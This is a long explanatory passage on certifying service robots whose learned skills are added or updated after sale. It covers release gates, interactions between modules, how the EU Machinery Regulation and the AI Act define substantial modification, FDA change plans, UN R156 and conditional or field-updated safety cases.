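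Qin and colleagues withdrew their claim that the layer made the robot safe with little loss of performance. They say that moving the forbidden zone and correcting the position would not restore the claim, because nobody has yet tested a repaired version. They argue that a safety mechanism needs evidence both that it intervenes when it should and that the robot still works. They recommend running a known good movement through the layer before testing it with attacks. A certifier could adopt this check with almost no extra effort.

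### A gate before release and a detector after it

The study's other experiment concerned updates. A release gate is a test that a new version of a module must pass before it replaces the installed one. Qin and colleagues trained modules on the two-arm task for 13 rounds with each of four random seeds. In rounds 5, 8 and 11, they secretly replaced the new version with one they had damaged by adding random noise to its parameters. This gave them 12 planted regressions, meaning new versions that perform worse than the old ones.

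They compared three ways of handling new versions.

- **No gate.** Every new version went into use.
- **Release gate.** The new and installed versions each made 30 fresh attempts. The new one went into use only if its average reward, the score used in training, was no more than 10% below the installed version's.
- **Rollback.** Every new version went into use, but a detector restored the previous one if reward fell more than 15% below its recent level, the median of the last three rounds.

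| Method | Planted regressions caught | Average loss of reward when one arrived | Mistakes with undamaged versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | None | 14.5% | None possible |
| Release gate | 12 of 12, before use | None | Rejected 22.5% |
| Rollback | 9 of 12, after use began | 17.6% | No false rollbacks |

The gate's perfect score was nearly guaranteed, according to Qin and colleagues, because they chose enough noise to push the damaged versions well past the 10% threshold. In the gate's own tests, those versions lost between 16.0% and 36.4% of their reward. Some of the gate's rejections of undamaged versions, 22.5% overall, may have been correct, because training can make a version worse than its predecessor even without added noise. The rate varied from 0% with two of the seeds to 50% with another.

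All three of the detector's misses came from the same seed, where losses stayed within the 15% it was designed to tolerate. Qin and colleagues then tested it with different amounts of noise. It never flagged undamaged versions, but it also missed all the mild damage, so any loss below the threshold goes undetected.

Small losses can also accumulate. The gate compares each version with the one before it, so five updates could each lower the reward by 9% and still pass. Together they would lower it by 38%, since 0.91⁵ ≈ 0.62. A maker could prevent this by also comparing each new version with the one the assessor originally approved.

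For a robot near people, a gate is better than rollback alone because it works before anyone is exposed to the new version. Rollback can't undo an injury, and it may not restore good performance either, because the surroundings may have changed since the old version learned its task.

### What the gate did not test

The gate measured reward on a single task and did not test safety. The safety layer was inactive during these experiments, and the software did not check whether a new version was compatible with other modules. Qin and colleagues ran the gate in separate experimental code and had not yet built it into the robot's runtime.

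Most importantly for modular robots, the gate never tested a changed skill alongside other, unchanged skills. The system had four modules, but all four worked on the same task, and the planted noise damaged all of them at once. The gate then compared the new set of four with the old set, so a problem in both sets would not have affected the result.

The study had a problem of this kind. Its documentation described the four modules as specialists in reaching, grasping, lifting and placing. When Qin and colleagues read the code, they found that each module had learned the whole task by itself, and that a clock switched control between them every 62 steps. One module would get the peg into the hole, and then the clock would switch control to another that did not keep it there.

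On average, the peg was still in place at the end of only 2.3% of the attempts in which it reached the hole. A single module with the same total amount of training kept it there 73.4% of the time. To confirm the cause, Qin and colleagues changed the rule so that whichever module got the peg in kept control until the end. The success rate rose from 3.3% to 26.7%, improving for all four seeds. They caution that the result comes from one task and one training method, and is not evidence about modules trained to do separate parts of a task.

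A gate for the example robot's door-opening skill would have the same weakness if it scored only how well the skill opens doors. Every version would pass, including the one involved in the door failure. When the hotel first installs the skill, there is also no installed version to compare it with, so the maker would have to test it against fixed requirements for the whole robot, such as never letting a door close on a person.

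### Staged upgrades and tests of combinations

A longer procedure catches more problems. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) check whether other modules can still call a new version of a skill, whether existing policies still constrain it, whether its behaviour has changed in undesirable ways, and whether the robot can still recover from a failure. The new version runs first in an isolated test and then in shadow mode, in which the robot's software executes it without letting it take over. If it passes, it goes into use with continued monitoring. The system can restore the old version at any stage.

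In simulations with six rounds of upgrades and 15 random seeds, this procedure put no unsafe versions into use. When new versions replaced old ones without it, 60% of activations were unsafe by the last round. The procedure lowered the task completion rate from 72.9% to 67.4%. Shadow mode revealed 40% of regressions that isolated tests had missed. Rollback worked in only 79.8% of the cases where performance drifted after release, so a maker could not rely on it as a safety function.

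Shadow mode also tends to miss interactions that pass through the physical world. A door-opening skill in shadow mode never holds a door, so the planner never reverses while the robot is holding one. To find the door failure, the maker has to let the skill move a real or simulated robot with the other modules running.

A compatibility check could at least identify which combinations need such a test. *ECM Contracts* (2026) proposes checking skills when someone installs, calls, combines or upgrades them. It argues that the check should cover a skill's assumptions about behaviour, physical resources, permissions and failure handling as well as its data formats. The check can compare only assumptions that developers have written down, so it would miss the door failure if nobody had recorded that the robot must stay put while holding a door.

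Testing combinations also makes the gate more likely to reject a harmless skill. Suppose a robot has ten features and the maker tests an eleventh with each of them. If every test had a 22.5% chance of rejecting a harmless skill, and the tests were independent, only 0.775¹⁰, or about 8%, of harmless skills would pass all ten. The real figure would probably be higher, because some of the gate's rejections may have been correct and the tests would overlap. The maker could loosen the threshold, but the gate would then miss more dangerous skills. Running more attempts per test is safer. Four times as many would halve the random error, but would raise the total for the ten tests from 300 attempts to 1,200.

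## When an added capability legally makes a robot a new product

Installing a skill can change who is legally responsible for a robot, even if the skill passes every test. In the European Union, this depends on whether the installation is a substantial modification, a change after sale that gives whoever makes the change the duties of a manufacturer. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, defines the term and applies from 20 January 2027.

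Under the directive it replaces, a substantial modification could already require a new CE marking, with which a maker declares that a product meets EU law, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*. But the directive gave little guidance on which changes counted, so makers, trade bodies and safety experts in each country had to decide for themselves.

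### Four conditions

Under Article 3(16) of the regulation, a change is a substantial modification only if it meets all of these conditions.

1. Somebody changes the machine, by physical or digital means, after its sale or first use.
2. The manufacturer neither foresaw nor planned the change.
3. The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
4. Dealing with it requires either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the existing safety control system, or extra protective measures for stability or mechanical strength.

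A download can meet the first condition, because the definition includes digital changes. The third condition is also easy to meet, since it sets no minimum increase in risk.

The fourth condition excludes the most changes. The regulation defines a guard as a physical barrier and a protective device as any other device that reduces risk. Suppose the change requires a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone who crosses it, at one of the hotel's doorways. The protective stop would have to process a new signal, so the change would meet the condition. If a fixed rail were enough to keep guests away from the arm, the change would not meet it, because the safety controls would work as before. The hotel cannot avoid the condition by leaving out the light curtain, because the condition applies if the change requires one.

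The preamble sets a looser test, under which an unplanned change that adds risk is substantial "when new significant protective measures are required". A new software speed limit might be a significant protective measure without being a guard or a protective device. EU courts use a preamble to interpret a law but not to override its articles, so the narrower wording of Article 3(16) should prevail if the two conflict.

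The second condition is the least clear, because the definition does not specify how precisely, or by when, the manufacturer must have foreseen a change. If the manufacturer can plan a change at any time, its own updates can never be substantial modifications, however much risk they add. If it must have planned the change before selling the robot, an unforeseen update in the robot's third year could be one. The preamble supports the stricter reading, because it refers to software updates that the manufacturer foresees when the product first goes on sale.

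### The duties of whoever makes the change

Under Article 18, anyone who carries out a substantial modification counts as the manufacturer. A hotel that did this would have to assess the risks, prepare technical documentation, show that the robot meets the regulation's safety requirements and sign a new declaration of conformity. It would also have to keep the documents for at least ten years and take corrective action if it later had reason to believe the robot did not conform. If the robot is one of several machines that work together, these duties cover only the machines whose safety the change affects.

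People who modify a household robot for their own use are exempt. If they install a dangerous skill, nobody becomes the new manufacturer unless a court decides that the developer or the store made the modification.

Dealers face a lower threshold. Under Article 17, an importer or distributor becomes the manufacturer if it modifies a product in a way that might affect compliance, whether or not the change requires a guard. A dealer could therefore become the manufacturer by installing a skill that a hotel could install itself without taking on new duties.

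### When software is a product in its own right

The regulation treats some software as a safety component, which needs its own conformity assessment. Software qualifies only if it performs a safety function, its failure would endanger people, and it is sold separately. The machine must also be able to run without it or with an ordinary component in its place. A person detector sold for use in many kinds of robot could qualify. The door-opening skill does not, because its purpose is to open doors, not to reduce a risk.

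The skill does not clearly fit any other category of regulated product. The closest is interchangeable equipment, a device that an operator assembles with a machine already in use to give that machine a new function. A powered attachment for opening doors might qualify, and its maker would have a manufacturer's duties. The words "device" and "assembled" suggest hardware, so a download that gives the existing arm the same function probably does not qualify. Its developer may have no duties under this regulation.

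A manufacturer that sells a robot for opening doors cannot keep door opening out of the conformity assessment by delivering the software later. The regulation's definition of machinery includes a machine that lacks only the software for the application its manufacturer foresaw, and according to the preamble, the machine's conformity assessment covers that software.

### Safety functions that learn

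The regulation sets stricter rules for safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". A notified body, an outside assessor approved by a national government, must take part in the assessment. The table shows how the rules apply to a camera-based person detector.

| How the detector reaches the robot | If it is self-evolving | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
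| Sold separately | Outside assessment | The maker's own assessment, if it follows EU-listed standards that cover every relevant requirement; otherwise outside assessment |
| Built into the robot | Outside assessment of the detection system | The maker's own assessment |

An important question is whether a detector counts as self-evolving if its maker trains it once and then freezes it. The testing company Intertek (2025) argues that learning before sale is enough, so most machine-learning components would qualify. Intertek's *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* makes the weaker claim that pre-trained models that adapt during operation "may" qualify.

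The preamble gives some support to both readings. It justifies outside assessment partly on the grounds that these systems are opaque and depend on data, which is also true of a frozen neural network. But it exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and only executes programmed functions. A frozen detector no longer learns, though nobody programmed its decisions in the ordinary sense. Intertek sells testing and certification, so it would benefit from the broad reading.

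Annex III, which contains the safety requirements, has several rules for machines whose behaviour develops after sale.

- The maker's risk assessment must include hazards that it can foresee from the intended development.
- The control system must not let the machine act outside its "defined task and movement space".
- The machine must be able to record data about safety decisions made by software, and the data must remain available for a year.
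- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times.

The limit on tasks fits badly with a skill store. A maker could define the task broadly, for example as "helping hotel guests", but would then have to assess everything that task might include.

Other rules apply to every machine. A robot must identify the software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence of any change to its software. It must also keep a log of new versions of its safety software for five years after each upload. After an accident, an investigator could use these records to find out which modules were installed, but not whether anybody had tested them together.

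### Amendments and guidance in 2026

The definition of substantial modification has not changed since 2023. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and amended three articles of the Machinery Regulation, but it did not change the definition or Article 18.

There is still no official guidance on the definition. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission's machinery experts approved the first four chapters of a guide on 5 November 2026. These chapters cover cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. A working group is reviewing substantial modification, and the editors had not yet fully approved the drafts on AI safety functions. The complete guide was due by the end of the year.

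Even the finished guide will not be binding, as the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirm. When the group discussed an ambiguous seat-belt rule, member states warned that courts would follow the legal text whatever the guide recommended.

Until the regulation applies, the German engineering company item recommends using older guidance, such as the German labour ministry's paper on substantial modification under the directive. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers to assess risks using current technical standards instead of waiting for new EU-listed ones. FME's *Transformation of machinery* (2024), a brochure from a Dutch industry association, stresses thorough documentation. A hotel that decides a skill is not a substantial modification would be wise to write down why.

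### Four additions to the example robot

Suppose the maker planned a door-opening skill before it sold the robot, and specified which kinds of door the skill would handle. Installing the skill creates a new hazard but does not meet the second condition, so it is not a substantial modification. The maker remains responsible and should have assessed the skill before the sale. If the maker overlooked the door failure, the robot may never have met the safety requirements, and the maker must correct or recall it.

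The second addition is another company's skill, which the maker offers in its store and which lets the robot lift suitcases. Suppose the robot weighs 60 kg, its wheels are 0.25 m to either side of its centre of mass, and the arm holds the suitcase 0.8 m out to one side. The robot tips over if the suitcase weighs more than 60 × 0.25 / (0.8 − 0.25), or about 27 kg. If the skill lifts suitcases of up to 30 kg, the robot needs a counterweight or a load limit. Both are measures for stability, so the change meets the fourth condition. (For stability, the definition refers to "measures" and not "devices", so a load limit in software could be enough.)

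The result then depends on whether the maker foresaw the skill, which the maker accepted into the store perhaps years after selling the robot. If a maker can plan a change at any time, accepting the skill probably made it a planned change. If the maker has to plan a change before the sale, the modification is substantial. It would also be unclear who carried out the modification, since the hotel chose the skill but the store supplied and installed it.

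For the third addition, a receptionist guides the arm by hand to teach it to pass key cards across a counter. The arm swings past the faces of seated guests. The maker planned for users to teach the robot, but not for this movement. The change is not substantial if the existing protective stop and force limits make the swing safe, but it could be if the counter needs a light curtain connected to the protective stop. Annex III also requires makers to prevent operators from changing settings or rules in ways that could be hazardous. That arguably includes taught movements, so the maker should limit the speeds and areas that a user can teach.

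The last addition is a retrained version of the person detector that triggers the protective stop. Suppose the new version is slower to recognise people in wheelchairs, which increases an existing risk. It replaces existing software and adds no guard or protective device, so even if nobody had planned the retraining, the change probably fails the fourth condition, unless the detector is now so poor that the robot needs another sensor. This result is odd because guests' safety depends on the detector more than on any other software in the robot.

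Other rules cover part of this case. If the detector counts as self-evolving and a notified body approved its design, the maker must inform that body of changes that may affect conformity. The maker must also correct any robots it has reason to believe no longer meet the requirements.

| Addition | Did the maker foresee or plan it? | New hazard or greater risk? | Measures that meet the fourth condition? | Substantial modification? |
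|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's door-opening skill | Yes | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Another company's suitcase skill | Disputed | Yes | Yes, for stability | Yes, unless the maker foresaw it |
| Taught movement | The teaching, but not the movement | Yes | Only if it needs something like a light curtain | Usually not |
| Retrained person detector | Depends on the maker's plans | Yes, in this example | Probably not | Probably not |

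### Dangerous changes that escape the definition

Suppose an outside developer supplies the door-opening skill and the maker did not foresee it. Installing it meets the first three conditions. To prevent the door failure, engineers could program the route planner not to reverse while the arm holds a door. That rule is not a physical barrier and is unrelated to stability or strength.

It might still be a protective device. The preamble mentions "digital devices" when it explains what a safety component is, and the planner's new rule reduces a risk. But the regulation's list of safety components has separate entries for protective devices and for software that performs safety functions, which suggests they are different.

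Even if the rule is a protective device, adding it to the route planner would not alter the safety control system, because the planner is not part of that system. Adding it to a certified safety layer would alter the system, so the legal result would depend on where engineers put the rule. They would then have a reason to put it in the software that assessors examine less closely.

A dangerous skill could also avoid counting as a substantial modification because the maker planned for it in general terms. For example, a maker might state in its documentation that owners can install skills for handling objects. If that statement is enough to count as planning for every such skill, no object-handling skill can be a substantial modification, however it interacts with the robot's other modules.

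The more changes a maker foresees, the more it has to assess before selling the robot. The regulation's preamble requires the risk assessment to cover foreseen software updates and the interactions between a machine's components. The regulation also counts the digital changes a maker foresees as part of the machine's lifetime, and protective measures must aim to eliminate risks throughout that lifetime. A maker who claims to have foreseen the door-opening skill was therefore also responsible for assessing the door failure.

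A maker also cannot avoid this work by failing to think ahead, because the assessment must include misuse that results from predictable human behaviour. A narrow definition has a practical advantage too. If every increase in risk legally made a hotel a manufacturer, hotels might delay updates, including ones that fix dangerous faults.

The reply is convincing for a specific plan, such as a named skill for certain types of door. It is much weaker for a general plan, because a maker cannot assess a skill that nobody has written yet. The maker can test the robot again once the skill is written, but the definition would not require a new conformity assessment then.

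The reply also doesn't cover skills that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen, if controlling their dangers requires only a change to ordinary software. The original assessment did not have to cover these skills, and installing them is not a substantial modification. If such a skill endangers hotel staff, EU workplace law still requires the employer to act, but that law does not protect guests.

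### The AI Act's rule on planned changes

The EU's AI Act, a separate law, defines substantial modification differently. A change counts if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. The change does not have to require a guard. For high-risk systems that keep learning after sale, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined at the initial assessment and described in the technical documentation.

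These rules are clearer than the Machinery Regulation about when a maker must plan a change and where it must record the plan. A general intention to offer more skills would not qualify for the exemption. If the AI Act's definition applied to the example robot, an unplanned door-opening skill would probably be a substantial modification, because it would give the robot a new purpose.

However, the Digital Omnibus took most AI in machinery out of the AI Act's direct scope. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, reports that the change came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time. The Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act's own high-risk rules begin to apply on the same date to AI in the other products they still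 cover directly.

EUROGIP, a French organisation that studies occupational risks, says in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that a manufacturer should no longer need separate assessments under the two laws, but that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

The Commission does not have to copy the AI Act's rule on planned changes, because Article 43 is not on the European Union's list of provisions that the new requirements must reflect. The list does include the rules on technical documentation, under which providers describe changes determined in advance. Robot makers might therefore have to document their planned changes without getting the exemption that Article 43(4) gives such changes.

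The amended AI Act generally requires the original provider to help whoever becomes responsible for a modified system by supplying documentation, information about known failures and technical access. The Machinery Regulation sets no matching duty for a robot's maker, so a hotel that became a manufacturer might have to assess software it cannot inspect.

Some skills could still bring a robot under the full AI Act. The machinery exemption covers AI that is high-risk because of its role in a product, but not AI that is high-risk because of its use, such as emotion recognition. A skill that judged guests' moods from their faces could therefore fall under the Act's high-risk rules from 2 December 2027, even if it never affected how the robot moved.

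### The United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the Machinery Regulation. Medical devices are an exception, and the FDA can approve a plan for changes to them in advance. Makers of most other robots do not need federal approval before sale, so they have no official certificate that a new skill could invalidate.

Federal workplace safety law applies mainly to employers, who must keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards. A hotel could break this law by installing a skill that endangers its cleaners, no matter who wrote the skill or whether the robot's maker planned for it. Guests depend mostly on state law about negligence and defective products.

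Under state law, a modification usually matters only after an injury. The traditional rule makes a seller strictly liable for a defective product that reaches the user without substantial change. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. New York's highest court held that the maker was not liable for a danger the alteration had created. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), which involved a meat grinder without its guard, the same court held that a maker may still have to warn users about modifications it can foresee.

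A robot maker that runs a skill store would struggle to rely on the first case, because it designed the robot for such changes and distributed the skill. The guest in the door failure would not have to show that the skill required a new guard. A court could consider whether the maker had sold an unreasonably dangerous combination or failed to warn the hotel about it, but only after the door had hurt somebody.

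## Ways to certify a robot whose capabilities will grow

The example robot arrived at the hotel with safety evidence for three modules and now runs four, so someone has to show that it is still safe. They could reassess the whole robot or only the parts that the new skill affects. A regulator could approve changes in advance or certify the maker's update process. The robot could also check while it runs that the conditions of its certificate still hold, and the maker could revise the safety case as data arrive from robots in use.

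For a rough comparison of testing times, suppose an assessor tests every pair and every triple of modules in 20 situations, such as corridors and doorways with and without guests. The example robot has six pairs and four triples, so this takes 200 tests, or about 17 hours at five minutes each.

### Reassessing the whole robot

The simplest procedure is to treat the robot with its new skill as a new product. The maker repeats the risk assessment and all 200 tests, and an assessor examines the complete file.

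Makers of medical devices in the United States face something close to this by default. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a significant change probably needs a new marketing submission unless the agency has already approved a plan that covers it. However, the new submission can refer to earlier ones for anything that has not changed, and reviewers concentrate on the changes.

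An assessor who repeats the whole assessment is most likely to notice the door failure, because nobody has decided beforehand that the planner and the protective stop are irrelevant to a door-opening skill.

The weak point is how often modules change. Qin and colleagues expect each module to be updated on its own schedule. Developers might retrain a grasping model when a new gripper arrives, and a navigation module when somebody remaps the site. If each of the example robot's four modules changed once a month, the maker would need 48 reassessments and 800 hours of testing a year for one selection of skills. The maker would probably release updates in batches, which would delay repairs to known faults.

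### Reassessing only what the change affects

Change impact analysis works out which parts of a system a change could make unsafe, so that engineers don't have to recheck the rest. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics and software, requires this analysis before any modification. The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, is adapted from IEC 61508. In outline, the procedure has four steps.

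1. Somebody requests the change and states which hazards it may affect.
2. Engineers analyse its effect on the safety of the system.
3. They return to the earliest stage of development that the change affects and repeat the work from there.
4. They test the changed module and the affected modules, then either validate the complete system again or run a set of regression tests, which check that things that used to work still do.

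For the door-opening skill, the maker would submit the analysis and the new test results to an assessor. The analysis can go in two directions. Tracing forwards, engineers ask what the skill affects. It moves the arm, which changes the robot's width and balance and may block the laser scanner, so the route planner and the protective stop need new tests. These tests would cover narrow gaps, tipping over and late detection, but not the planner reversing the robot while the arm holds a door.

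Tracing backwards, engineers ask what can affect the skill. Its grip on the door depends on the wheels staying still or moving forwards. The planner can reverse the wheels after 10 seconds without progress, and the protective stop can cause that delay. This trace leads to the door failure, but engineers might well skip it because the planner and the protective stop have not changed, and the word "impact" suggests looking only at the consequences of the new code.

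If the analysis keeps every pair and triple that includes the new skill, the maker runs 120 tests instead of 200. The saving grows as the robot gains modules. When an eleventh module is added, the maker runs 1,100 tests under the same rule instead of 4,400.

A mistake in the analysis is dangerous because it also removes the test that would have exposed it. The BMW experts, who were unaware of so many dependencies, would have left many affected features off their lists. Learned skills make this problem worse. Qin and colleagues point out that a retrained skill has no changelog and that developers can check its behaviour only statistically. Engineers can often show that a change to ordinary code is confined to one function, but after retraining a skill, it is safer to assume that anything it does may have changed, within whatever limits other software enforces.

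### Approving changes in advance

A predetermined change plan describes future changes and the tests they must pass, and a regulator approves it along with the original product. The FDA runs the best-developed scheme, for medical devices that contain AI. Its guidance is not binding, but Congress has authorized the plans by statute. The current edition of the guidance, issued in August 2025, keeps the three-part plan structure of the 2024 edition.

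- The description of modifications lists each planned change. It specifies whether the change happens automatically, and whether every device receives it or only those at certain sites.
- The modification protocol covers data, retraining, tests and the release of updates. The maker has to fix the pass criteria in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, explains how one change affects another, and describes the combined effect of them all.

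This scheme is unusually relevant to feature interaction because its impact assessment must also cover effects on the device's other software and on its hardware. The protocol should provide for testing the entire device after each change and after all the changes together. These tests compare a new version with both the original device and the latest one, so small losses cannot accumulate unnoticed as they can with a simple release gate.

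If a new version fails its tests because of the change itself, the maker must record the failure and leave the change out. If the maker departs from the plan, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can respond with a seizure or an injunction.

In return, makers can introduce the listed changes without another submission. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* describes an approved plan for the Apple Watch feature that looks for irregular heart rhythms. Apple listed software changes that defined "the region of potential changes" to its algorithms and provided a protocol for testing them.

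The door-opening skill could go into such a plan only if it kept the robot within its original intended use. The FDA also recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes. If the robot was approved for carrying drinks along corridors, opening doors would be a new use and could not be included. If the approved robot already opened doors with round handles, retraining that skill for lever handles would fit the plan well. The scheme therefore suits improvements to existing skills better than new skills added to a store.

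If the skill did qualify, the regulator would review the plan before the skill was finished, and the maker would later run the 120 tests itself. Testing the complete device with the one new skill would exercise all three modules together, because the planner and the protective stop are already in the robot. This would reveal the door failure only if the plan included a guest who blocks the doorway. The maker might think to include one while carefully answering the question about other software functions.

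The method covers less when owners choose their own skills. If a maker adds ten changes to every device in the same order, only 11 versions exist, but ten optional skills allow 1,024 combinations. Testing each skill alone and then all ten together would leave most of those combinations untested.

Few makers have used the scheme so far. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorised between 2023 and 2025, or 5.4%, had an approved plan. Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who did the count, suspect that there are barriers not yet identified. Of the 43 plans, 90% reported a list of modifications, but only 72% reported an impact assessment, which is the part that deals with interactions. That was the lowest figure for any of the four elements the researchers looked for. They worked from FDA databases, so some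 assessments may exist without appearing there.

The FDA has also drafted a policy that would extend such plans to medical devices in general. For robot skills, the nearest equivalents are research systems. Qin and colleagues describe one called AgenticRobotics, in addition to their own release gate. AgenticRobotics accepts a new version of a robot's learned behaviour only on recorded evidence, and it measures how often it accepts a bad one. It chooses among versions during development, and no regulator approves its criteria.

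### Certifying the update process

Vehicle regulators have a different way of handling software that keeps changing. Regulation No. 156 (UN, 2021) requires an approval authority to assess the manufacturer's system for managing updates. The resulting certificate lasts at most three years. The authority can check the system at any time and withdraw the certificate if the manufacturer no longer complies. Each type of vehicle also needs its own approval, for which the authority or its technical service tests a sample vehicle.

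For every update, the manufacturer's process must be able to answer several questions that matter for feature interaction.

- Which other systems does the updated system depend on, and which depend on it?
- Is the update compatible with the last known hardware and software of each vehicle that will receive it?
- Does the update add a function that the vehicle lacked when it was approved?
- Do the old test results still cover the vehicle?
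- Will the update affect any other system that the vehicle needs to operate safely?

If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer has to notify the authority, which can accept the change or demand further tests. The process certificate lets the manufacturer decide which updates affect the approval, and the authority relies on those decisions, but the vehicle still needs its own approval.

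The rules also require a vehicle that receives updates over the air to restore the previous version, or reach a safe state, if an update fails or is interrupted. This requirement does not cover an update that installs correctly but then interacts badly with another module.

UN Regulation No. 156 is the most widely adopted scheme of its kind. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists 61 contracting parties on its page *UN Regulation No. 156* (2026). It also records that the UN's vehicle forum adopted a revised version by 42 votes to none in November 2025. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, names ISO 24089 as the closest technical standard. Under proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026), manufacturers would demonstrate compliance through documents, presentations and audits.

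Suppose robot makers worked under the same rules. Before the hotel could download the door-opening skill, the maker's process would have to compare it with the modules on that robot. This suits a skill store, because two hotels with the same model may have installed different skills. The process should then record that door opening is a new function and that tests of the other three modules no longer cover the robot. The certificate's limits would at least be on record, and somebody would have to decide what to test next.

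The maker uses its own process to decide how many tests to run. It could run all 120, or it could conclude that the skill leaves the protective stop unchanged and run only a few. The authority might never look at that decision, since it audits the process and only some of the results. A maker can follow an orderly procedure and still answer the question about other systems incorrectly. The scheme would catch a maker that never asks about interactions, but it offers little protection if the maker asks and overlooks the doorway.

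### Certificates that the robot evaluates

Some safety questions can't be answered until the robot is in use, because the answers depend on what the owner has installed. *ConSerts*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, argues that when systems connect to one another after delivery, producing a final safety case during development becomes virtually impossible. It proposes conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, which Schneider et al. describe as moving part of the safety assessment to runtime, when the unknowns have been settled.

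A ConSert resembles a contract with several grades. For each guarantee a module can offer, the certificate contains a formula that combines demands on other modules with conditions that sensors can check. Assessors certify the formulas before sale. Schneider and Trapp show how to turn them into models that the running system can evaluate. A certificate for the door-opening skill might look like this.

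| Guarantee | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Holds a sprung door open while the robot drives through, without letting it close on anyone | The wheels never reverse while the arm holds a door; the person detector covers the door's path; the grip sensor works |
| Opens only doors that stay open by themselves | The grip sensor works |

When the hotel installs the skill, the robot checks whether its modules guarantee what the skill demands. The planner has no guarantee about reversing while the arm holds a door, because its developers never considered doors. That demand is therefore unmet, and the robot opens only doors that stay open by themselves. If the planner's developers later publish a version with the missing guarantee, the robot can start using sprung doors. If a sensor then fails, the robot can stop using them without waiting for an engineer.

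This approach has an advantage over the others because the old module's developers do not have to foresee the new skill. If they have said nothing about it, it is blocked. Testing also takes little work. If the assessor tries the skill in 20 situations for each of the two guarantees, that makes 40 tests of the skill by itself, and the check at installation is quick.

Like any check of written assumptions, this one fails if the skill's author leaves out the requirement about reversing. The robot's certificate would then remain valid even though the robot could let the door swing onto a guest. The method also needs a shared vocabulary. A planner that guarantees "no backward motion during manipulation" may satisfy the requirement, but the robot can confirm this only if someone has defined the two phrases to mean the same thing. A strict check could also prevent many skills from running on older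 robots.

ConSerts do not seem to have spread far beyond research. Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture*, the first part of an introduction for practitioners, says the approach has so far been accessible mainly through scientific publications.

### Safety cases updated from field data

A robot can also supply evidence about assumptions not stated in its certificate. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires developers to attach measurements, called safety performance indicators, to the claims in their safety case. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim is in doubt and the developers have to investigate. In 2015, Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed a more automated version, the dynamic safety case, in which software monitors the evidence during operation and prompts engineers to revise the argument.

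A sensible indicator for the door-opening skill would be the number of times the robot lets go of a door before it has finished driving through. Suppose 300 robots each pass through 100 doors a day, and the planner interrupts one passage in 1,000 by reversing. The maker would receive 30 reports on the first day and could withdraw the skill. Catching the failure this way would take less foresight than with any other approach, because the person who chose the indicator would not need to know that the planner reverses after 10 seconds, or even that a planner was involved.

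But guests would be exposed to all 30 of those events. Collecting enough field data to show that a dangerous event is very rare also takes a long time. If robots complete n passages without an injury, the injury rate per passage is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. To show that it is below one in 10 million, the maker would need 30 million injury-free passages. The 300 robots would take 1,000 days to complete them, and a change to the planner or the skill could make the earlier data irrelevant.

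Indicators that count near misses are therefore more useful here than those that count injuries. A maker could also start with a few supervised robots, although 10 robots would average only one early release a day.

### The five approaches compared

The table follows the door-opening skill through each approach, with the two parts of the last one on separate rows.

| Approach | What the maker or author submits | Who checks it | Tests for the new skill | Would anyone notice the door failure? |
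|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassess the whole robot | The complete safety file | An assessor, before use | 200 | Yes, if a test guest blocks the doorway for long enough |
| Reassess what the change affects | An impact analysis and new results | An assessor, before use | 120 | Only if the analysis also covers what can affect the skill |
| Approve changes in advance | Planned changes, tests and an impact assessment | A regulator reviews the plan; the maker runs the tests | 120 | Only if the plan includes a blocked doorway |
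| Certify the update process | A description of the process, with records open to inspection | An authority audits the maker | As many as the process requires | The process should show that the old tests no longer apply, but might go no further |
| Conditional certificates | Guarantees, conditions and evidence for each module | An assessor before sale; the robot after installation | 40, of the skill alone | The robot avoids it if the author wrote the right demand |
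| Safety case with field data | Claims, indicators and thresholds | The maker, with an independent assessor | None beyond those before release | Yes, after guests have met it |

The test counts assume 20 situations, but the approaches would rank similarly with another number. None of them specifies a test with a guest in the doorway. A full reassessment partly makes up for this by running more tests, and field data do so by recording the failure after it happens.

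Makers could combine several of these methods. A certified process could use impact analysis to select the tests, and a field indicator could detect interactions that the analysis missed. This would cost little more than the impact analysis alone, and it would catch a maker's oversights better than a second review of the same documents.

### When maker, author and store are different companies

In all these examples, the maker could look inside every module. With a skill store, one company may build the robot, another may write the door-opening skill, and a third may run the store. The hotel chooses what to install.

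Under Regulation No. 156, the vehicle manufacturer has the main responsibility for the update process, whoever wrote the software. If the necessary information is a trade secret, the UN requires the manufacturer or its suppliers to disclose enough for the authority to make its checks, and the authority must keep it confidential.

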